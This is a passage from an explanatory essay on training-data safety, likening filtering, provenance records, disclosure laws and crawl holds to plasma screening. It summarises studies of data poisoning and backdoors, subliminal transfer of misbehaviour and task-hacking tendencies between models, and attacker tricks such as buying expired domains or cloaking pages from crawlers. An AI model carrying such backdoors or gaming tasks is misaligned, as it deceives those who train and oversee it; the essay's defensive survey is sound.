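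Sampling is probably most useful for choosing sources, as long as the developer tests individual websites instead of huge collections. With 400 pages from each site and a 5 per cent limit, a developer would almost always reject a site where 10 per cent of the pages were bad and accept one where 2 per cent were. The limit would still admit the site imagined earlier, whose 250 planted documents make up only 2.5 per cent of its 10,000 pages. To keep out that kind of site, a developer would have to investigate the whole source after recognising a single planted document, just as a plasma centre traces a donor's earlier donations after finding that the donor is infected.

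The data standard would make such an investigation possible. Developers must record the web address of each sample taken from the web and label each batch of training data so that they can trace its contents. Assessors then check these records for at least 1,000 samples from each type of source. Sampling easily finds missing addresses if they are common. With complete records, a developer who discovers one planted page can find every other sample from the same site.

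## Filtering and rewriting text before training

A developer who can't find a few bad documents by sampling can run the whole corpus through a filter. This is the nearest counterpart to virus inactivation, because it treats everything and doesn't rely on trusting particular sources. But a filter removes only what it can detect, whereas solvent and detergent destroy any enveloped virus they reach, including undiscovered ones.

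### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a corpus and trained models on the rest. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the parameters can undo this with a little further training. A model that never learned the material should be harder to misuse.

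The filter has two stages. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Software searched the corpus for these terms and sent any document containing at least two of them to a small classifier, which assessed the text as a whole. More than 91 per cent of documents contained fewer than two terms and skipped the classifier, so it used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training required.

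The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything that the word search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main corpus. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, so the word list alone removed a lot of harmless text.

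The result was hard to measure. The standard multiple-choice test covers fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and the unfiltered model scored only a little over 50. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they lost nothing on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

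The team then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore any hazardous knowledge to the filtered models.

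The researchers acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good training text would be harder for an attacker to obtain, since the test and the documents it was based on cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering gave little protection when the prompt contained the relevant information. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made such answers harder to get, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. A model that can search the web may find such text itself, though a person with the same search tool could read it without the model's help.

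### How long the knowledge stays out

Anthropic tried a similar filter on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that the filter lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss elsewhere. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Because that advantage was small to begin with, the result is weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

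Later experiments mostly used medicine as a stand-in, because small models can learn enough of it for researchers to measure how much filtering reduces their ability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better in larger models, but removing words and phrases preserved more ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability.

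In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second step to filtering. After removing medical documents from the training data, they showed the model some of the removed text every 50 training steps and reversed the usual training update, making the model worse at predicting that text. To test how long the effect lasted, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions.

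| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone did, with little change in its general ability. The team used slightly different settings at that size, so the trend is less exact than it looks. Plasma manufacturers also combine two steps that work in different ways, so that the second can deal with viruses that survive the first.

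The document-filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to catch up with the unfiltered one, whereas 305 million were not enough to undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. This is probably mostly because the tests were different. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer questions about viruses. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model was also small, so it was fairly easy to match.

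Even so, models need little text to relearn filtered material when filtering is the only protection. Pretraining text grew about ninefold from the smallest model in the table to the largest. The text needed for relearning fell slightly with document filtering and rose by less than half with token filtering, so in both cases it shrank as a share of the pretraining text. Marosi and Antal (2026) found a similar pattern in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They withheld the training signal for particular skills from models of chess, Othello, molecules and web text. A chess model that had never been explicitly trained to respond to check ranked the legal responses almost as well as one that had. When they supplied the withheld data later, the models needed only a small fraction of what an untrained model would need, and that fraction shrank as the models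 improved. A model with 7 billion parameters regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better on larger models. A larger filtered model falls further behind its unfiltered counterpart, but its general ability helps it catch up quickly once someone provides the missing text. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. Inactivated viruses, by contrast, cannot become infectious again after the vial leaves the factory.

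*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has approved. The chess result suggests that they sometimes can, although chess has far more regular rules than virology.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers later improved some of the model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

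Filtering also produces only one model, which is a drawback when vaccine researchers need knowledge the developer wants to withhold from everyone else. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative that confines each hazardous subject to its own removable set of parameters. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a set worked about as well as filtering. With four subjects, a single training run gave 16 possible versions of the model. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and it warns that some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

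### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Removing unwanted text can also make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a clean web corpus mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the toxic share from 0 to 25 per cent in five-point steps.

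Training on more toxic text generally made the untreated models more abusive, but also easier to correct. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes, worked best on the model trained with 10 per cent toxic text. The table compares that model with the clean one on prompts about minority groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is less toxic. Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers.

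| Later treatment | Clean corpus | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress it with fewer side effects.

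The last row exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering damaged the toxic-data model's ability to handle ordinary language more than the clean model's. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the toxic-data model did about equal damage, so comparing those two is fairer. On these prompts, the toxic-data model then scored 8.2 and the clean model 19.8, but on a second set they scored about the same, at 14.3 and 13.3. The researchers also attacked both models with 200 prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46 per cent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the toxic-data model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

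O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this benefit applies to tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge. Any model that can write can insult people, whereas the details of a virus come from a small number of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it covers a broad area of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour. Rathi and Radford's results fit this view. After their models were trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often, because it only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

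The toxic-data result resembles the Gammagard outbreak only in that removing unwanted material weakened a protection. In the Gammagard case, better screening removed antibodies that had restrained the virus. Those antibodies were separate from the virus and acted on it before any patient received the product. In the experiment, the toxic text was itself the contaminant, and it helped only when the developers treated the model afterwards. Without that treatment, the text made the model worse. Vaccination is a closer comparison, since it exposes the immune system to something resembling a virus so that the body can recognise the real one.

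Pages that report on harmful material or argue against it are more like antibodies, and harm filters tend to remove them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 253,000 web pages to tell harmful text from text that only discusses harm. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged were reports about harmful subjects.

Quality filters can have a similar drawback. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that, for large language models with enough computing power, using no filter can work best.

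### Rewriting text instead of removing it

A developer can keep useful material by rewriting harmful pages instead of removing them. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter language model rewrote such text to explain its risks and add context, producing more than 100 billion tokens. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes two other treatments. One turns the worst passages into examples of a harmful request and a polite refusal. The other scatters a warning label through harmful text so that the model being trained learns to associate the label with harmful content.

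Rewriting comes closer than filtering to treating every document, as heat or detergent treats a whole batch of plasma. But the model that does the rewriting can add traits of its own to the text. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), summarised by Gisler, He and Qiu in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), demonstrated this. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher trained to misbehave also passed on its misbehaviour through numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with bad associations. The German-speaking model described earlier also learned from lists of numbers.

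Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose by having a teacher model paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11 points more often. The effect was small for wolves and elephants and not clearly present for owls. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student still chose dolphins 18 points more often. A filter that checks meaning would pass such text, because the paraphrases are accurate.

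In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed only between models that shared a base model. Their mathematical explanation also required the teacher and student to start with the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions to this condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared many pairs of small Pythia models and counted the runs in which a student ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group. This happened in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student came from the same model, with a median increase of 35.3 points. When the two differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, the figures fell to 19 per cent and 0.8 points. Among OLMo models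 the increases were closer, at 9.6 and 2.5 points respectively.

The condition mattered even less when the student learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities instead of from text the teacher wrote. The preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers often use such probabilities from large models to train small ones.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the instruction used in its training, but in only 13 per cent without any instruction, close to its normal 9 per cent. Tang and colleagues later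 produced transfer by training a whole model, though a very small one, so LoRA is not essential. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated task, but its results also depended on the exact set-up.

When a developer rewrites web text for training, the risk probably depends on which model does the rewriting and which one learns from it. The risk seems greatest when a model generates text to fine-tune a copy of itself. A new model pretrained from scratch starts with different parameters from the rewriter, so it is more like the cases where Tang and colleagues found a weak effect. But Gisler, Nief and Tang all fine-tuned existing models, and it is unclear whether a tiny effect would build up over hundreds of billions of rewritten tokens.

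Rewriting also concentrates the risk. If one model rewrites every page, a fault in it can reach the whole corpus, as if a single donor had given plasma to every pool. But a developer can examine that model far more thoroughly than a collection centre can examine a donor. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each text and testing that model for unwanted traits. The case for provenance records is strong here, because a text's origin may reveal a danger that its content doesn't.

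### Replacing the web with synthetic text

Some developers go further and produce much of their corpus with models, much as drug companies made recombinant factor VIII without pooled plasma. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes rephrasing existing web pages from writing new, textbook-style material. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, models and source texts for rephrasing, and used the best recipe to create a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

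The usual objection to rewriting is model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on earlier models' output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), these models first lose rare kinds of content and later produce text with little variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when each generation trains only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

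*Context Collapse* also cites a much more alarming proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. More than 0.1 per cent of the web is almost certainly synthetic by now, and models have continued to improve, so the proof's assumptions probably don't match how developers train models. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a collapsed model can still be useful.

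Rephrased web pages seem safer than text that a model invents, because each one is based on something that exists independently of the model. But a faithful paraphrase repeats any false claims in the original page, and a planted document could still work after rewriting if its effect depended on its meaning. Rewriting would be more likely to break a backdoor that relied on an exact string of characters. The developer would still need to keep a store of human-written text, and could no longer assume that recent crawls would supply it.

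### Testing a filter with known material

The log reduction factor gives plasma manufacturers a common measure of how well a treatment works, but there is no agreed equivalent for text. O'Brien and colleagues counted the fine-tuning steps a model withstood, Chen and colleagues used exam scores, and Rathi and Radford used computing power. Nobody can convert one of these measures into another or add them up across several filters.

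Researchers also have no agreed set of test contaminants for data filters. Virologists can test with a cattle virus in place of hepatitis C because the two are closely related. Medical text is a convenient substitute for text about weapons, but there is less reason to expect a filter to treat the two alike. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus to exclude medicine, while text about weapons is presumably much rarer and harder to label.

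Both problems arise because harmful text does not differ physically from useful text. The same virology paper can help one reader design a vaccine and another make a pathogen more dangerous. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and those labels were also imperfect. When the researchers added random errors, even a small increase made the filter noticeably less effective. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the resulting choice between leaving dangerous text in and throwing useful text away.

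A developer could still run the spiking experiment outlined earlier, adding known harmful documents to a copy of the raw crawl. Staff should format these documents as ordinary web pages and count how many get through the filter in each language, style and subject. To include the worst cases, they could hide short harmful passages in harmless pages or have a model reword the documents. They should also add harmless documents on the same subjects to measure how much useful text the filter removes.

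The number of test documents limits the reduction factor such an experiment can demonstrate, just as the amount of added virus does in a laboratory. If none of 3,000 documents survived, the developer could be 95 per cent confident of a reduction factor of about 3. Demonstrating a factor of 5, which the billion-document corpus described earlier would need, would take about 300,000 documents. These would have to differ from one another, since 300,000 versions of one article would mostly test the filter's response to that article.

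Two published experiments come close to this design. In one, the simulation of planted comments described earlier, about 4 per cent of the comments survived both text extraction and filtering, a log10 reduction factor of 1.4. However, those filters were designed to remove low-quality text, not harmful text.

Chen and colleagues did test harm filters, on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. The best of their six classifiers scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms. If it made both kinds of error equally often, it missed about 4 per cent of the harmful documents, which is again a factor of 1.4. But when they added this classifier to their chosen filter as a second step, the model trained on the filtered text showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real web pages differed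 too much from the model-written documents. A plasma manufacturer would face the same problem if its small-scale copy of a production step didn't behave like the full-scale step.

They also tried flagging documents that contained names from a list of hazardous terms. This did not consistently help, perhaps because the main classifier already caught the same documents. The result supports the caution about adding the reduction factors of two filters that may miss the same documents.

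Counting the test documents that get through filtering doesn't show whether they affect a model, so a developer would also need to train one and test what it learned. Real facts are poor markers. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that removing the text that supported a set of facts lowered models' accuracy on those facts by only 3 to 4 points. Invented facts would work better, because a model could hardly know them unless the test documents had got through.

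Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge their filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and describes detectors for specific harms as future work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the documents published with models often omit how much data the filters removed. Even with that figure, outsiders would not know how much harmful text remained.

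## Training-data disclosure in the European Union and California

Outsiders could judge a developer's filters better if they knew what was in the training data. The European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about this data. The plasma master file, in which a manufacturer describes its whole plasma supply to regulators, shows how detailed such a record can be.

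### What the EU asks developers to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each model's training content. This applies even to free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template for these summaries.

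The summaries are mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright and data protection. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use them to study risks in the data, but the template has no question about planted documents or hazardous knowledge. The required detail depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest |
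| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own web crawls | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users of the developer's products | Which products the data came from |
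| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of its type, so at most 33 text datasets can count as large. Small companies need to list only the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The domain rule has a large gap, because it applies only to pages that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl's archives count as a public dataset, so a developer who took all its web text from them would have to name Common Crawl but no individual websites. This gap would matter less if the developer also identified which monthly crawls it used, since anyone can look up the addresses in each one. Ranking domains by amount of content also favours big sites, whereas a poisoner may need only a small one. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*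 also reported uncertainty about the rule's scope.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks only for the total size of each type of data, in three bands, and not for the exact mix of sources. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Dolma 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a corpus one-thousandth the size. Maynard, who compares the published summaries, found that a model with three billion parameters was in the same top band as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

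### What developers must keep for the authorities

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, cleaned it, and looked for unsuitable sources. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

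This documentation resembles a plasma master file more than the public summary does, because both are written for regulators and can include confidential details. However, European regulators must receive the plasma information before they approve a medicine, while the AI Office may never request the documentation. Regulators also inspect plasma collection centres, but nobody carries out comparable inspections of the websites that supply training data.

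### The first year

The duty to publish applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the campaign group Open Future, warned that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

Few large developers published summaries of their training content at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

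The number of summaries rose quickly around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 by 7 August. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, along with 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but don't.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had published no summary. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

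The AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the template properly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data. Rights holders still have to prove that in court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

### Two published summaries

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Commission's template. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

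| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Public sources named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Own crawler and dates | GPTBot, March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Websites crawled | Types of site only | Types of site, and endings such as .com |
| Share of each source | Not given | Not given |
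| Models that generated data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Types of model only |
| Removal of illegal content | Methods that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking |

According to these documents, part of Claude Opus 5's training text came from physical texts that Anthropic acquired, and OpenAI used a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which domains to exclude. Both companies also bought or otherwise obtained private datasets, which they describe only in general terms.

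Readers can't tell which of Common Crawl's crawls the companies used, how much text their filters removed, or whether a particular page was in the corpus. Omitting the shares is consistent with the template, but omitting the domain names is harder to defend, since the template explicitly calls for them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found no developer that had listed the websites it crawled.

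In its summary, OpenAI gives March 2013 as the start of its crawling, more than two years before the company existed, and doesn't explain why. The date may refer to pages that someone else collected, or to when the pages first appeared.

The AI Accountability Lab graded GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's summary C and D+. The grades depend partly on how much weight the researchers chose to give each of 242 criteria. They also measure how well a developer completed the template, rather than how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI, for example, received an A for usefulness, but it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information.

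Some small developers did much better than the large ones. The Swiss AI Initiative received an A and an A+ for its Apertus models, and the French company Pleias received two A+ grades. The large companies probably have the resources to provide as much detail, as Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues, though they may face more lawsuits.

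### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the summary must address twelve topics, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, the collection dates, any cleaning or processing, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal information.

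California's law requires more disclosure than the EU in some respects, but it doesn't require a list of individual works. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on one of their drawings. A summary might show which dataset to check and when the developer collected it, but probably not whether it included the drawing.

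Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training-data law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the legal complaint, in which xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company also argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and is too vague.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not rule that the law is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit court of appeals heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

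xAI has meanwhile published an EU summary for Grok 4.5. That somewhat weakens its argument that a high-level description would destroy its trade secrets, although California's questions are not identical to the Commission's.

### Arguments about how much to disclose

Rights holders think the European template requires too little disclosure. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticises it, as do other media and creative groups that had called for more detailed rules. Authors need to know whether a developer used their work before they can seek payment, and a list of types of website doesn't show this.

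*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Stanford, makes the more general criticism that current laws mostly require descriptions of training data, even for goals that need access to it. The most limited form of access is a membership query, in which someone submits a document and learns whether it was in the training data. Descriptions are also hard to verify from a finished model, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and an outsider who doesn't know what is missing can hardly prove that a developer left something out.

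Developers' strongest argument for secrecy is commercial. Choosing sources and setting their proportions is expensive, and a competitor who knew the result could skip that work. The advocacy group CAIDP replies in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it took from other people. That is a good reply about the names of sources, but a weaker one about the proportions, which are the developer's own work.

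Cost matters more for small developers. The digital-rights group EFF opposed a separate California transparency bill, AB 412, because it threatened small developers (Mullin, 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*). The grades for Apertus and Pleias suggest that even small teams can afford to produce the EU's summary, but checking every work for copyright would be far more expensive.

Privacy and security are better reasons to limit publication. Releasing a whole corpus would republish any personal information in it. A detailed list of trusted sites and filters would also help a poisoner decide where to post. Plasma manufacturers avoid most of this problem by giving the master file to regulators instead of the public. AI developers could likewise give regulators full lists of domains and rejection rates, and still answer questions from the public about whether particular material is in the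 corpus. The Commission already recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

### Tracing one document

A fully open corpus allows the most thorough tracing. Anyone can download Dolma 3 and search it for a sentence or a web address, so a researcher who discovered a planted page could look for copies without the developer's help. However, few leading developers are likely to publish their corpora, for the reasons above.

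The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Olmo 3, also has a tool called OlmoTrace that finds long runs of words in a model's answer that appear exactly in the training data, then displays the documents that contain them. A match proves that the text was in the corpus, but not that it caused the answer. The tool also misses paraphrases. It could quickly find the documents planted to create a backdoor, but only if the person searching already knew the trigger.

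Provenance standards cover datasets that pass between organisations. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published a standard set of fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. If every supplier filled them in, a developer using a dataset assembled from other datasets could see what each one contained. But a supplier can leave a field blank or enter something false, and the fields describe a whole dataset without identifying its individual pages.

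A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character produces a completely different code, so a developer can record each document's hash when it passes the filters and check before training that nobody has altered the document. A matching hash doesn't show that the original document was harmless. Developers also can't use these hashes to find near-copies, because even a new date at the top of a page changes the code.

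Hashes could also let a developer prove that a document was in the corpus without publishing the corpus. The developer would combine the hashes in pairs, repeat this with the results until one hash remained, and publish that hash before releasing the model. To prove later that a document was in a corpus of a billion, the developer would need to supply only about 30 other hashes, totaling less than a kilobyte. Publishing the final hash would stop the developer from secretly changing the record afterwards, but it would not prove that the developer had trained the model on that corpus and nothing else.

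In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and New Zealand recommended several of these measures in joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, and protect it with hashes and digital signatures. For datasets that consist of links to web pages, it recommends storing a hash of each page's content so that users can tell whether the page has since changed. The guidance is voluntary, and its integrity checks work best against tampering after collection, because a poisoned comment posted before the crawl is hashed with the rest of the page and passes the check.

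### A web address is not a donor

These tools identify a text, whereas a plasma centre identifies a person, whom it can question, retest and turn away. When a domain's owner lets it lapse, anyone can register it and replace its content. Security researchers led by Nicholas Carlini showed in 2023 that about $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of a large image dataset. Nobody can buy a plasma donor's good record. One web address can also have many authors, especially in a comment section, so excluding it because of one person's post would exclude everyone else's writing too.

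Developers can partly make up for this. Public registration records usually show when someone has re-registered a lapsed domain, but not always when an owner has sold a domain. A developer could treat such a domain as a new donor and ignore its earlier record until it had passed several more checks. The developer could also treat comments as a separate source from the articles above them and apply stricter rules to the comments.

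### Holding a crawl and checking it again

Planted text doesn't become easier to detect over time, as an infected donor does during the inventory hold. Holding a crawl therefore helps only if someone removes the text from the source site in the meantime, such as a moderator who deletes a comment or an owner who repairs a hacked site.

How long a hold should last therefore depends on how quickly people remove planted text. Suppose that half of what remains disappears in every period of *h* days, and that the developer drops any text that is gone when the hold ends. After *t* days, the number of planted documents left from an original *N* is

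remaining = *N* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The table applies this to 1,000 planted documents. The removal times are purely illustrative.

| Time for half to disappear | Left after 60 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| 30 days | 250 | 125 | 16 |
| 180 days | 794 | 707 | 500 |
| Never removed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On well-moderated sites, a 60-day hold could leave too few poisoned documents for the gibberish backdoor to work, since it failed with 100 and worked with 250. The hold would achieve very little on neglected sites and nothing on a site the attacker owns, where the text would still be there at the second check. An attacker could also show crawlers a different version of a page from the one human visitors see, so visitors would have nothing to report.

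The second check is harder to interpret than a blood test. Pages change or vanish for many innocent reasons, such as a redesign or an unpaid hosting bill, so dropping all of them would waste a lot of good text. Looking for patterns might work better. If similar comments disappeared from hundreds of unrelated sites within weeks, they were probably spam, and the developer could search the held crawl for other copies that no moderator had found. That would make the hold more effective than the table suggests, unless the attacker had worded every comment differently.

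Checking could take fairly little work because Common Crawl already revisits most pages and a developer could compare the versions without fetching those pages again. Pages new to a crawl would have no earlier version, so the developer would have to wait for a later visit to check them.

Developers would also have to train on older data. Anthropic's summary lists July 2026 as the end of its crawling and 23 July as the release date of Claude Opus 5. If the model trained on pages from that month, the newest were at most about three weeks old at release, so even the shorter American plasma hold of 45 days would have excluded them. OpenAI's crawling ended in May, about three months before GPT-6 Astra's release, but that time also had to cover training. A developer could avoid most of the delay by holding only comments, new domains and other high-risk text, and using pages from established sources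 immediately.

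## The withdrawal of LAION-5B compared with plasma recalls

Holding a crawl and checking it again can only catch bad material before training. If someone finds contamination later, the developer has to try to recall the data. The German non-profit LAION faced this problem in December 2023 with LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. LAION had taken the links from Common Crawl and did not distribute the images, so users downloaded them from the listed addresses. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of the list.

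### What the Stanford search found

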